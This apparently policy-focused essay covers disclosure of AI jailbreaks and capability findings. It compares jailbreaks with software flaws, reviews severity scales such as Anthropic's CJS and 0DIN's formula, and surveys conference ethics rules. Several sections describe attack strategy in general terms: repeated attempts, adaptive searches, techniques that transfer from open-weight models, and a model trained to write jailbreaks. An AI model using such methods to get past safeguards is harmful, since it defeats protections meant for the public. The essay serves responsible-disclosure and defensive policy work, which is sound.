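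In July Pliny claimed to have a universal jailbreak but withheld it, citing fear of further model bans. The claim is weak evidence that the jailbreak worked, because jailbreakers gain status from such claims and nobody else can test a withheld method. The stated reason is easier to believe, because Fable 5 was no longer the only model to be restricted. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, the US government had also decided to restrict access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

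Earlier speakers kept quiet because they feared being sued or losing a job or client. Pliny said the fear was that everyone would lose access to the model. This is a strange deterrent because it most affects people who like using the product they are attacking. Someone who wanted to misuse a jailbreak would have the same reason to keep it secret.

Private reporting does not fully solve this. A jailbreaker can now send a finding to Anthropic without publishing it, but Anthropic has promised to tell the government about significant findings. Amazon reported its bypass privately, and the model was offline within days.

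## How AI jailbreaks and capability findings differ from software flaws

Anthropic handled Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 much as a software company handles a bug. It studied the report, shipped a fix and invited researchers to report more. Those steps work for software because software flaws usually meet certain conditions, but AI findings meet only some of them.

### When publishing helps defenders

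Shevlane and Dafoe set out those conditions in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), after a dispute over GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI at first held back the larger versions, fearing that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews, and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Its critics also argued from computer security. Aaron Gokaslan, one of two students at Brown University who rebuilt the model and published it, compared OpenAI's delay of several months with the month or so common for software flaws. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, argued that researchers need such tools in the open to guard against misuse. Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI researchers were applying conclusions from software security to AI without checking that they held.

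A publication can help attackers and defenders at once. In Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, the balance depends mainly on these questions:

- Would attackers get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or hearing it from each other? Would defenders?
- Can attackers understand the research and put it to use?
- Does an effective fix exist, or is the weakness part of how the system works?
- Can defenders get the fix to everyone who needs it at a bearable cost?

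Publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to apply a finding but not to discover it themselves. Releasing code with a paper lets less skilled people apply the finding too. AI tools can now rebuild attacks from published papers, so withholding code gives less protection than it used to.

The answers to these questions favor publishing software flaws. A patch often takes weeks to write, removes the flaw completely and reaches many customers automatically. Attackers are also fairly likely to find a flaw on their own. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a weakness in door locks that a researcher published in 2003. Anyone with one ordinary key to a building could work out the master key, and the only complete remedy was to give up master keys.

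Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI flaws to be more like flaws in locks than flaws in software, because AI misuse often exploits social habits. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and a software patch can't stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

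That conclusion doesn't apply directly to jailbreaks. A jailbreak defeats a particular developer's safeguard, so somebody can respond, unlike with the faked voice. Security flaws also vary more than the contrast suggests in how easily they can be fixed. Cisco fixed Lynn's bug in April 2005, but many router owners had not installed the update by July, and Boston's fare cards kept the same basic weakness for 15 years. A flaw in a chip inside millions of cards has more in common with the locks than with a browser bug.

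Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the common excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing. They say researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is a good rule for work that several groups are about to finish. The rule is less convincing when they extend it to results that add little to existing literature, because withholding something attackers can already read doesn't protect anyone.

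### A jailbreak has no complete fix

A programmer fixes a buffer overflow by changing the faulty code, and that overflow stops working on every machine with the new version. Jailbreaks rarely come from faulty code. Models learn what to refuse, and classifiers learn what to block, from examples. Both can fail on wording unlike those examples, and an attacker can keep rewording a request.

Anthropic warned at launch that no model could be fully resistant to jailbreaks, and it adds that software vulnerabilities are generally easier to find and patch. The company had a reason to lower expectations just after the shutdown, but tests by others also suggest that jailbreaks are hard to prevent. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests run by the AI security company Gray Swan, includes attempts to get help with chemical weapons. In November 2026, a single attempt broke the safeguards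 of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 1.4 percent of the time and those of Google's Gemini 4 Neon 5.7 percent of the time.

A low failure rate is different from a patch because attackers can try more than once. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)^n. At 5.7 percent, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once after 12 attempts, and at 1.4 percent after 50. Real attempts are not independent, since some requests may never work however often someone tries them. A developer can also suspend an account that keeps setting off its filters.

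In *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models*, Franco (2026) tested four families of automated attack on the two models, using 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as successful only if at least two of three AI judges confirmed it. Both models resisted the majority of attacks. They stopped almost all static obfuscation, which disguises a request in a fixed way. Most of the successes came from adaptive attacks, which use the model's answers to improve the next attempt.

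Once a developer has seen a fixed prompt, it can train a filter to recognise that prompt, as Anthropic did with Amazon's technique. But an adaptive search method can produce new prompts after the old ones stop working. Researchers who withhold their successful prompts but publish the search method may therefore be releasing the more dangerous part.

The difference is easy to exaggerate, because a software patch removes one flaw from a product that probably contains others, just as a new classifier blocks one technique. But a patch for an overflow usually has no downside for customers once they have installed it, whereas Fable 5's new classifier made the model worse at ordinary debugging.

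Developers can still make jailbreaks much more expensive. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimated what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. It reported that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood its attacks, while breaking Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. So the lack of a perfect fix does not excuse a developer whose model is cheap to jailbreak.

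### One technique, several models

Jailbreaks can need less adapting than Lynn's exploit, which attackers had to tailor to each router. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, a podcast episode from September 2026, describes jailbreaks found on small open-weight models that transferred directly to the most advanced systems. An attacker can therefore develop a jailbreak on a downloaded model, where no company is watching, before trying it on a commercial one.

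Jailbreaks can also work on models released after the one they were written for. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI reported that low-skill attacks got past the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, 98 to 100 percent of the time in every area it tested. These included chemical and biological threats, cyberattacks and terrorism. One public jailbreak written for the previous model worked unchanged on the new one. Its publication evidently had not led DeepSeek to fix the problem, so AI developers may not respond to publicity as software vendors often do.

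Jailbreaks that transfer between models make coordinated disclosure harder because they may affect several competing companies. A researcher who tells only one of them leaves the others exposed when the paper comes out. Telling all of them increases the risk of a leak, as Kaminsky found in 2008 when a company he had briefed published the details of his DNS flaw. Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with concrete ways to report a jailbreak. It helps that people who report a Fable 5 jailbreak are allowed to tell other affected companies, but many of those companies have no obvious place to send the report.

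Software flaws can affect many products too. The Mifare chip was in transit cards and building passes in many countries, and Lynn's technique could work with other overflows in Cisco's software. Not every jailbreak transfers. FAR.AI tested its four models under identical conditions and got very different results, so success against a weakly protected model is little evidence that a technique will work on a well-protected one.

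### Copies that nobody can recall

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model. If a safeguard turns out to be weak, the developer can publish a better version but cannot change or withdraw the copies people already have, so users who want the old behaviour can keep it. They can also remove an added filter or train the model further until it stops refusing.

Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, tested eight open-weight models for Cisco and found weaknesses in all of them. They compared single-message attacks with attacks spread over several turns of a conversation. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports the same general concern from October 2026, when Chinese developers in particular had embraced such models.

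Under Shevlane and Dafoe's questions, the case for publishing a jailbreak of an open-weight model is mixed. Publishing it does little to protect the model itself, because the developer cannot fix copies it has already released. But it may also add little danger, because someone who can remove the safeguards by further training doesn't need a clever prompt. A paper may still help companies that build products on the model and can add their own filters, or a developer deciding whether to release the next one.

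The more worrying results carry over to a commercial model with strong safeguards, or make an open-weight model more capable than anyone thought it was. A better method of drawing out an open-weight model's dangerous abilities would work on every downloaded copy from the day of publication. Delaying publication would then help only if someone used the time to protect the likely targets, for instance by patching software the model could attack.

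The Fable 5 shutdown was possible only because customers used the model on computers that Anthropic or its partners controlled. If Anthropic had released the weights, the government's order could have stopped further downloads from the company but not the use of existing copies.

### Findings that reveal no flaw

Capability elicitation might show that a model can find a certain kind of software vulnerability, either on its own or with the right tools. This ability is not a flaw to repair, and customers may be paying for it. The developer can still restrict access, add a filter or train the next model differently.

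OpenAI was worried about GPT-2's ability to write plausible text, which was what it had built the model to do. A disclosure deadline would have made little sense because there was no date by which the ability would be fixed. The people who ran websites full of reviews and comments needed time to prepare, but they did not own the model.

The parts of a capability finding can carry different risks. The fact that a model can do something may be enough for a government or a software company to prepare. The method of eliciting the ability is more useful to an attacker, and working prompts, code or a fine-tuned model are even more useful to an unskilled attacker. Shevlane and Dafoe make a similar distinction between a paper's insights, its code and its model weights, which help people with different levels of skill. The fact alone can sometimes be a strong hint, as the announcement of Kaminsky's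 flaw was, but a statement that a model scored well on a private test usually reveals much less.

The parts are not always easy to separate. A prompt that safety researchers wrote to make a model act out bad behaviour for a test may need only small changes to become a jailbreak. Researchers then have to treat their own test materials as sensitive, even if their paper is not about jailbreaks.

Whether a capability is dangerous also depends on what other available models can do. Anthropic says it aims to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find, but sees a benefit in letting the model find those that many others can. By that standard, a finding can become less sensitive without anyone fixing anything, because other widely available models have become able to do the same thing.

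### Where hosted models are easier to protect

The differences so far mostly favour caution, but a fix to a model that runs on its developer's computers reaches users faster than a fix to most software. The developer changes the filter once, and every user gets the new version immediately. Cisco had to persuade the owners of its routers to install an update, and Boston had to replace cards and machines. Anthropic trained, tested and deployed its new classifier in less than three weeks, and nobody outside the company had to install anything.

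Fixes for hosted jailbreaks are therefore easier to distribute than fixes for many software flaws, even if they are worse fixes. An embargo of a few weeks could be enough in a case like Amazon's. Anthropic has promised to begin deploying preliminary measures immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using against power grids, and to staff its main reporting channels around the clock.

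A company hosting a model can also search its records for a published technique and suspend the accounts that use it, whereas Cisco could not generally see what was happening on its customers' routers. This doesn't work well if the harmful requests look like ordinary ones, as "fix this code" does.

Jailbreaks may also be easier to rediscover than software flaws, since trying one takes only a chat window and some persistence. The yearly rediscovery rates discussed earlier are for software, and nobody seems to have measured them for jailbreaks. If jailbreaks are rediscovered often, keeping one secret protects little and publishing it does little harm. Simple requests are probably rediscovered more often than techniques that took experts months to develop.

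A central fix depends on the developer's willingness to make one. Even FAR.AI, which Gleave leads and which tests models for many developers before release, finds that companies listen but dispute how serious a finding is, set their own timetables and do not guarantee that they will act. Software researchers made much the same complaint about vendors and responded by threatening to publish.

### Four criteria for severity

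In June 2026, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It wanted to reduce disputes about how serious a jailbreak is by letting developers and governments describe it in the same terms. Software security already has such a scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), and Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes the new proposal as explicitly modelled on it.

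Anthropic published a fuller draft after Fable 5 returned. It is called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, or CJS, and has four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the technique takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, including other AI models. It scores highest if the output matches an expert's work, or greatly speeds up experts, and misuse would have severe consequences.
- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only a single vulnerability scores zero.
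- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack, once the attacker knows it.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public technique gets the full score, and one that a trusted researcher is keeping confidential gets zero.

The four scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise, assessors can raise the level, for instance if no remedy is likely soon or if the jailbreak has revealed a serious new flaw in widely used software, but they cannot lower it.

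Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had led a model to find it that month, when no other tool could, the gain would have been large. If a jailbreak led a model to do the same thing today, the gain would be zero, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, has since proposed a CVSS-style rating for jailbreaks, as Ferreira (2026) reported on 10 November in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. It grades jailbreaks on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match the first three of Anthropic's criteria.

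### Three findings on the scale

The table applies Anthropic's four criteria to two older talks and the Amazon report. The grades are the author's judgement. Anthropic designed the scale for AI models, so it fits a router or a train ticket only loosely. Here, "available tools" means those available at the time.

| Criterion | Cisco router technique, 2005 | Boston ticket attack, 2008 | Amazon report on Fable 5, 2026 |
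|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Medium. It turned crashes into takeovers, but FX had shown the general idea. | Low to medium. Forging tickets was a new ability, but the prize was free travel. | None shown. Weaker models produced the same results. |
| Breadth | Medium. It could work with other heap overflows in Cisco's system. | None. It worked on one city's tickets. | Low to medium. It worked on several programs, for one kind of task. |
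| Ease of weaponization | Low. The attacker needed a suitable flaw and had to tailor the attack. | High with the checksum, low without it. | Medium. The prompt was simple, but several manual steps followed. |
| Discoverability | Low before the talk, high within hours of it. | Low. The students withheld the checksum, though the MBTA made part of their work public. | High. The request was an ordinary one, and Moussouris published it. |
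| Overall | Medium, and higher once the slides were out | Low | Informational (CJS-0) |

The order seems about right, and the router technique is clearly the most serious. The Boston score is low even though the MBTA obtained a court order, and the Amazon score is the lowest despite the most drastic government response.

The Amazon score is also the least certain, because Anthropic's comparison used only the easy flaws in the report. If the technique helped Fable 5 find flaws in harder code that other models missed, capability gain could rise from none to high, and the scoring would no longer stop at the first step. Using the scale in June would have made clear to both sides what they disagreed about, but would not have settled it.

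Discoverability causes a different problem, because a confidential technique scores zero on this criterion and the score jumps when the researcher publishes. Someone using the scale to decide whether to publish would rate a technique as less severe because it was still secret. Anyone grading a technique before a planned publication has to assume that attackers will read the publication.

### What the criteria leave out

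The CJS scale measures danger but not how much a publication helps defenders, which is half of Shevlane and Dafoe's framework. Lynn's talk scores higher than the Boston talk, but it also gave router owners a pressing reason to install an update that Cisco had already released. A high score is a reason to be careful about how a finding is released, but it doesn't by itself show that the finding should stay secret.

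The scoring treats fixability only as a possible reason to raise a score. The four criteria don't include the most important distinction for publication, which is whether the model is hosted or already on thousands of other people's computers. An assessor could raise the score of an open-weight jailbreak because it can't be fixed, but the assessor decides by how much.

The criteria also don't count how many companies' models a technique works on. Breadth refers to targets and types of attack. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, a rival scale from a programme that pays researchers for reporting flaws in AI models, gives this a good deal of weight. The score runs from 0 to 10:

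Score = 10 × (0.25 × share of vendors affected + 0.15 × share of models affected + 0.3 × flexibility across subjects + 0.3 × danger of the output)

Under 0DIN's formula, a technique that gets half marks for both flexibility and danger scores 3.65 if it works on one of five vendors and one of ten models, and 7 if it works on all of them. That difference helps a researcher decide whom to warn. But the formula leaves out what attackers can already do without the jailbreak, and including that is the best feature of Anthropic's draft.

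Anthropic's draft covers only cyberattacks. Jailbreaks that produce help with chemical or biological weapons, which Gray Swan and FAR.AI both test for, would need their own definitions of an expert-level result and of the tools already available. A capability finding that bypasses no safeguard has no score. Such a finding may still worry a government more than a jailbreak does, as Mythos's abilities may have in June 2026.

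The scale also doesn't specify who should do the scoring. A developer has reason to score a jailbreak of its own model low, and the researcher who found it has reason to score it high. Companies would probably still contest severity under the new scale, as Gleave complains they do, but both sides would at least have to identify the criterion they disagreed on.

Finally, a score applies to one model at one time. It can fall as other tools improve, as Log4Shell shows, or rise while the technique stays the same. For example, the public jailbreak for DeepSeek's older model also worked on the newer one the day that model was released, so anyone who had kept a copy could use it immediately.

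## What venues require and what authors do today

Conferences and journals that receive jailbreak papers have no agreed severity score to use, because Anthropic's scale is still a draft. They rely on ethics statements, rules about artifacts (the code, prompts, data or model files that come with a paper) and the judgement of reviewers and chairs. The rules are still changing, sometimes from one year to the next.

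### Telling the owner before submitting

For its 2026 security conference, USENIX expected researchers to report a vulnerability to whoever could fix it as soon as they found it. Authors who wanted to wait had to argue convincingly that waiting was better for users or the public. USENIX could reject a paper if its authors had told nobody before submitting and had no such argument. Authors also had to state whom they had told and what happened as a result. USENIX reasoned that attackers may find the same flaw independently, which fits the rediscovery figures for Chrome and Android. For flaws that affect many organisations, it suggested reporting through a coordinator such as CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. That would also suit a jailbreak that works on several companies' models, although USENIX wrote this guidance for software flaws.

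NeurIPS (2026) tells authors in its code of ethics that if they expose a security vulnerability, they should "follow the responsible disclosure procedures of the system owners". The owner writes those procedures and NeurIPS sets no limit on what they may contain, so an owner could ask for silence until a fix is ready, and a jailbreak may never have a complete fix. Under the USENIX guidance, by contrast, authors have to tell the owner but keep control of the timetable, as long as they can defend it.

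Owners' conduct in earlier cases is a reason to worry about this. Cisco wanted Lynn to wait a year, FireEye went to court over a draft that had already been revised to satisfy its lawyers, and Volkswagen's lawsuit delayed a paper by two years. Many owners also have no reporting procedure. Gleave counted only two leading AI developers with concrete ways to report a jailbreak. However, NeurIPS lists this advice among measures it "proposes", so reviewers would probably forgive authors who gave an unresponsive company fair warning and then published.

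USENIX has also advised researchers who experiment on live systems to reduce even small risks to users, if necessary by choosing a harder method or a smaller experiment. USENIX considers it unethical to foresee a harm, cause it anyway and then write about how others might avoid it. The 2014 attack on Tor would have had trouble meeting this standard.

Authors who broke a product's terms of service had to weigh the risks of doing so, but USENIX let them leave some or all of their reasons out of the paper. This was probably wise, because a written admission would help the company's lawyers.

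### What reviewers can do

USENIX made ethics sections compulsory in 2025. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues report in *Reflection, Education, Consistency* that it rejected more than 20 percent of papers in the first of that year's two submission rounds, mostly because the section was missing. For 2026 it required a separate appendix with a fixed title, and could reject a paper if the title was wrong. Authors also had to attest that their plans for the work after publication were ethical.

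For 2027, USENIX "strongly" encourages the appendix but does not require it. It expects papers using established methods to need little ethical analysis, and wants authors and reviewers to concentrate on work with new or substantial risks. Reviewers still assess the ethics of every paper, including the likely effects of publishing it. They can ask the authors for more information, and the chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds.

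There is a good case for the change, because some of the 20 researchers whom Hantke and colleagues interviewed warned that too much regulation would produce mere compliance, such as ethics sections written by language models. But authors who have given little thought to misuse are probably the most likely to skip an optional appendix, so reviewers have to notice the problem themselves.

Few reviewers specialize in ethics, so several conferences have a committee for ethically difficult papers. Hantke and colleagues describe the usual process at the leading security conferences. A reviewer flags a paper, and one or two committee members examine it and ask the authors questions. The committee then makes a recommendation, and the program chairs decide.

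NeurIPS works in much the same way. In 2026 it asked each ethics reviewer to take up to five papers, mostly during two weeks in July. These reviewers can suggest changes but cannot reject a paper. The program chairs can reject one on ethical grounds regardless of its scientific quality, but only in extreme cases. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS stresses that the process is not a punishment, and that authors whose papers were rejected on these grounds in the past received guidance and an invitation to resubmit. This works well when the problem is, for example, missing consent from the people in a dataset. It is less clear how authors could revise a paper whose main finding is itself the danger.

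NeurIPS can also revoke a paper's publication status if the authors broke its code. Revocation punishes the authors but cannot recall copies people have already downloaded.

*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) adapted its guidelines from those of NeurIPS but asks for more when a paper introduces a new attack that could help malicious users. It expects such a paper to include defences or other mitigations, "as is standard in computer security". Happe and Cito's survey, described below, suggests that AI hacking papers seldom include them.

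Reviewers also have less power over a dangerous paper than it seems, because both USENIX and NeurIPS let authors post a paper online while it is under review. Rejecting a paper that is already public denies the authors a publication but does not keep the method secret. Authors therefore often decide whether to make a method public, months before any ethics reviewer has read the paper.

Peer review can also make it harder for careful authors to withhold dangerous details or withdraw a paper. NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers and the authors' replies, so an author who explains a withheld step to convince a sceptical reviewer may end up publishing it. At USENIX in 2026, authors could not withdraw a paper once the period for answering reviewers had begun. The rule was presumably meant to stop authors from withdrawing a paper that was doing badly and submitting it elsewhere, but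 it also applied to those who learned at that stage that their finding was more dangerous than they had thought. For 2027, authors can ask the chairs to approve a withdrawal.

### Sharing artifacts and withholding them

Scientists share code and data so that others can check their results, and for 2026 USENIX made this a condition of acceptance. Authors had to submit these artifacts with their papers or justify leaving them out. USENIX listed unpatched exploits among the things authors might have good reason to withhold. If reviewers rejected the justification, authors had to provide the artifacts for the paper to be accepted.

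When only some files in an artifact were dangerous, USENIX also let authors put those files in a permanent archive that grants access on request, but they had to publish the rest. If they restricted harmless files as well, USENIX would rescind the acceptance. This seems to me the best of the current rules, because it stops authors from using one dangerous file as an excuse to withhold all their code. But in an archive such as Zenodo, which USENIX recommended, the authors normally decide who gets access.

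The wording of the exception has changed too. For 2026, authors could withhold an attack method to prevent its use "before defenses are deployed", which suggests a temporary delay. For 2027, USENIX accepts "adversarial risk" as a reason and mentions no end date. The newer wording fits jailbreaks better, since a complete defence may never arrive, but it also makes permanent withholding easier. As a partial safeguard, USENIX asks authors to show reviewers any artifacts that will stay private, if they can. Reviewers can then check the result, but more people have a copy of the attack.

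NeurIPS gives authors two instructions that are hard to follow together. They should release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards, such as making users accept a code of conduct, but they should also provide enough information for others to reproduce their results. Authors can meet the second requirement with a description instead of the code, which helps if the dangerous part is a large program or a trained model. It does not help much with a jailbreak that consists of one prompt, because a description detailed enough to reproduce the jailbreak also lets readers use it.

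The field's habits also favour release. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) report in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* that the most widely used jailbreak benchmarks publish their prompts, and that one of them, JailbreakBench, requires open attack artifacts from anyone who submits results. They point out that this makes the benchmarks less reliable as well as creating a safety risk, because developers can train a model to refuse the published prompts, which improves its score without making it harder to jailbreak in general.

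### Embargoes and publication

Authors can ask USENIX to embargo an accepted paper until the conference opens, which in 2027 will be on 11 August. Without an embargo, USENIX publishes papers from the first submission round sometime after mid-January. An embargo can therefore delay publication by almost seven months.

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Submission deadline | 25 August 2026 | 26 January 2027 |
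| Deadline to request an embargo | 11 February 2027 | 1 July 2027 |
| Release of embargoed papers | 11 August 2027 | 11 August 2027 |
| Days from submission to release | 351 | 197 |

Both periods are more than twice as long as the usual 90-day disclosure deadline. Even the shorter one would have covered the five months the MBTA wanted for fixing its paper ticket, though not the many years it took to deal with the CharlieCard. Authors can choose to embargo only part of a submission. In its 2026 instructions, USENIX asked them to specify whether to embargo the paper, the abstract, the title or the author list. Hiding the title can matter because an expert can work out a lot from a few hints, as Kaminsky's 2008 announcement showed.

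The embargo ends on the conference's opening day whether or not a fix is ready. Neither the company nor the authors can keep moving the date, which protects authors from the indefinite wait faced by the researchers Volkswagen sued. If the flaw is still dangerous in August, the authors can only publish the paper as it is or remove something from it.

USENIX can also take down a paper while a copyright complaint about it is unresolved, and it bills the authors for any costs. The rule is aimed at authors who use pictures, audio or video without permission. A company could still try to use it against a paper that includes some of its code, since Cisco claimed copyright in the code snippets on Lynn's slides.

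### Rules at practitioner conferences

On the submission form for its December 2026 London event, Black Hat "strongly supports" coordinated disclosure but does not require it. Applicants can report that they have not told the vendor. MEACS, the DEF CON community, requires vulnerability research to follow responsible disclosure.

Black Hat asks applicants about new tools, planned demonstrations and any plans to publish the work elsewhere first, including how much they would reveal. It does not ask how someone might misuse the research. It asks whether the speaker's employer sells related products, but not whether the employer has approved the talk. Asking about approval might have revealed the problem sooner in the Tor case, but it would not have helped with Lynn, whose employer submitted the talk itself.

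Some organisers limit the audience instead of the content. Skytalks, a series of talks within the Las Vegas conference BSidesLV, bans recording so that speakers can discuss unfinished research or criticise a vendor, according to BSidesLV's *Call For Papers*. Attendees can still repeat what they hear, and a recording ban would have done little about the Cisco and Boston slides, which got out in other ways.

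According to the Shostack + Friends Blog, academic program committees often do not count a Black Hat talk as a publication, so a researcher can speak there first and submit a paper on the same work later. The attack may then become public before any academic reviewer has considered its ethics.

### What authors of AI hacking papers do

In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito (2026) examined how authors handle these questions. They studied 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 whose authors built AI agents for penetration testing, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The agents choose and carry out attacks themselves, although some wait for a person to approve each command. Happe and Cito found 35 of the papers through a database search and the other 19 by following citations to two early papers in the field, one of which was their own.

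| What the authors reported | Papers, out of 54 |
|---|---|
| Protecting the experiment, for example by isolating the agent | 49 |
| Recognising that someone could misuse the agent | 31 |
| Publishing the code | 21 |
| Publishing attack prompts but not the code | 6 |
| Withholding or restricting the code for security reasons | 4 |
| Giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers | 4 |
| Bypassing a model's safeguards | 9 |
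| Telling the model's developer about the bypass | 0 |

Half of the papers therefore came with code or prompts that an attacker could use. Authors gave security as a reason for holding back in only four of the others, and in the remaining 23 they did not mention whether the code was available. Some may have been cautious without explaining it, and others may never have got round to publishing their code.

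Happe and Cito counted specific countermeasures in eight papers, about a quarter of those that recognised the danger. In four of the eight, the countermeasure was withholding or restricting the code. Only the other four gave defenders a measure aimed specifically at AI attackers, such as traps designed to waste an AI agent's time. Another 13 papers offered general security advice, which should still help because most of the agents used well-known attacks.

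Authors who released code or prompts recognised the risk of misuse in 19 of 27 papers, compared with 12 of 27 for the rest. They may have felt a greater need to justify themselves. But Happe and Cito found some of the papers through citations. These were preprints missing from the database, and their authors tended both to release more and to discuss ethics more. The pattern may therefore depend more on who writes such preprints than on the decision to release.

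Only one of these papers reported a new software vulnerability, and its authors disclosed it to the vendor. Nine reported bypassing a model's safeguards, and none mentioned telling the developer. Happe and Cito think researchers have come to see such a bypass as a by-product that isn't worth disclosing.

They may be right in many cases, since developers have probably seen many people tell a model that a test is authorised. The survey also covers only what authors wrote down, so some may have contacted a developer without mentioning it. In three other cases, the authors told developers about dangerous abilities they had seen in a model. Still, if nobody reports a bypass, the developer cannot judge whether it is trivial.

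Most of the 54 papers came out before the 2026 ethics rules, so the survey does not show whether those rules work. Happe and Cito doubt that the rules will change much, since authors can meet most of the requirements by describing risks without reducing them. By their count, all six security conferences they compared could reject papers over ethics in 2026, but none required every author to discuss misuse. In an earlier paper with a third author, *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), they proposed that venues require a structured assessment at submission. It would cover how much the work helps defenders compared with attackers, what safeguards it has, whether the authors could reverse a release and how easily others could deploy the tool.

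An assessment at submission would still come late. In Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity research is getting new ethics rules*, Paschal Amusuo, who co-wrote a guide to the 2026 USENIX requirement, says many researchers, himself included, considered risks only when writing up their work. By then the tool exists and its authors have a strong interest in publishing it.

Authors who withhold something may withhold the wrong part. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) trained a model to write jailbreak prompts without refusing and tested it on Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. It succeeded in 4 of 15 conversations. Owiredu-Ashley withheld the attack prompts but released the code and the model that wrote them, so anyone with enough computing power can generate new ones. The danger is probably small here, because three of the four successes came on the first message and needed no sophisticated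 search, but withholding only the prompts would protect very little if the attacker were stronger.

### Published results with parts removed

MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, was more systematic about what to leave out of its October 2026 jailbreak results. Maple and colleagues tested eight open-weight models on 264 harmful requests, first in plain form and then disguised with known jailbreaks. The average share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08 to 18.65 percent. They published each model's overall grade and how much worse it did under attack, but gave the results for each kind of harm and for each kind of attack only as averages across all the models. Readers can therefore see which models do worst against jailbreaks overall, but not which one is easiest to jailbreak for help with weapons.

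Maple and colleagues withheld that breakdown mainly because it was not accurate enough. The AI system that judged the answers made more errors than MLCommons was aiming for, and could only rate an answer as a violation or not. Each kind of harm also had only 24 original requests. If a model gives unsafe answers to 20 percent of 24 independent requests, the 95 percent margin of error is about 16 percentage points, even with a perfect judge. Disguising the same 24 requests in several ways reduces that margin less than adding new ones would. The researchers plan to publish the breakdown once they can attach margins of error.

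They made an exception for weapons of mass harm, where they expect never to publish more than averages across models, because the worst outcomes would be catastrophic and attackers lack specialised knowledge. For child sexual exploitation, they expect to release results for each model later, because child-safety experts told them these would help organisations that respond to such abuse.

Maple and colleagues also withheld the attack prompts, the templates and the code, both to avoid helping attackers and to stop developers from training on the test. They judged each release by the worst realistic harm, because nobody can take back a published result. Authorised auditors and researchers can ask to see the full evidence. So far, Maple and colleagues mention only one review, in which a member organisation of their consortium reviewed the attack code. Some of the authors work for companies that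 develop AI models, including Google DeepMind, Microsoft and NVIDIA, so a review by someone outside the consortium would be more convincing.

Sometimes the company being evaluated decides what the public can read. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI automating research and development. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), its staff saw five passages missing from the public version. Anthropic also gave them a private document with some of the evidence behind its claims, including an internal review of the report and some results from monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up the company's research.

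A company can have good safety reasons for such cuts, but it may also want to keep the information from competitors, and outsiders cannot tell how much each reason counted. The same problem arose with FireEye, which called the details it wanted removed both a trade secret and a risk to its customers.

Evaluators can tell readers how much the missing parts of a report matter. METR stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, that apart from exceptions it noted, nothing the companies had redacted was important to its conclusions. This helps readers judge how far to trust a redacted report, although they still have to take the evaluator's word for it.

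## How a venue can decide on a dangerous AI paper

Most large conferences can now reject a paper on ethical grounds, but rejection is a crude response to a paper that is partly useful and partly dangerous. The disputes since 2005 suggest that a venue would do better to ask about danger when a paper arrives, leave the decision to people with no tie to the affected company, choose the mildest restriction that deals with the problem, and keep to its decision unless somebody brings new information. Some conferences already do parts of this, but none described so far does all of it.

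### Ask before the programme exists

Cisco took Lynn's talk seriously only after Black Hat listed it, and the MBTA learned of the Boston talk from a supplier who had seen the programme. By the time they objected, the organisers had printed the slides or copied them onto CDs. A venue should therefore put its questions on the submission form, and announce no title until it has dealt with the answers. Five questions would have exposed most of the trouble in the earlier cases:

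- Who could fix the problem or protect people from it, when did the authors tell them, and what did they reply? Tor's developers spent months trying to get this information from the Black Hat speakers.
- Has the authors' employer or university approved the release? Black Hat got the answer for the Tor talk two weeks before the conference.
- How did the authors get their material, and what agreements did they accept? Volkswagen's injunction depended on this.
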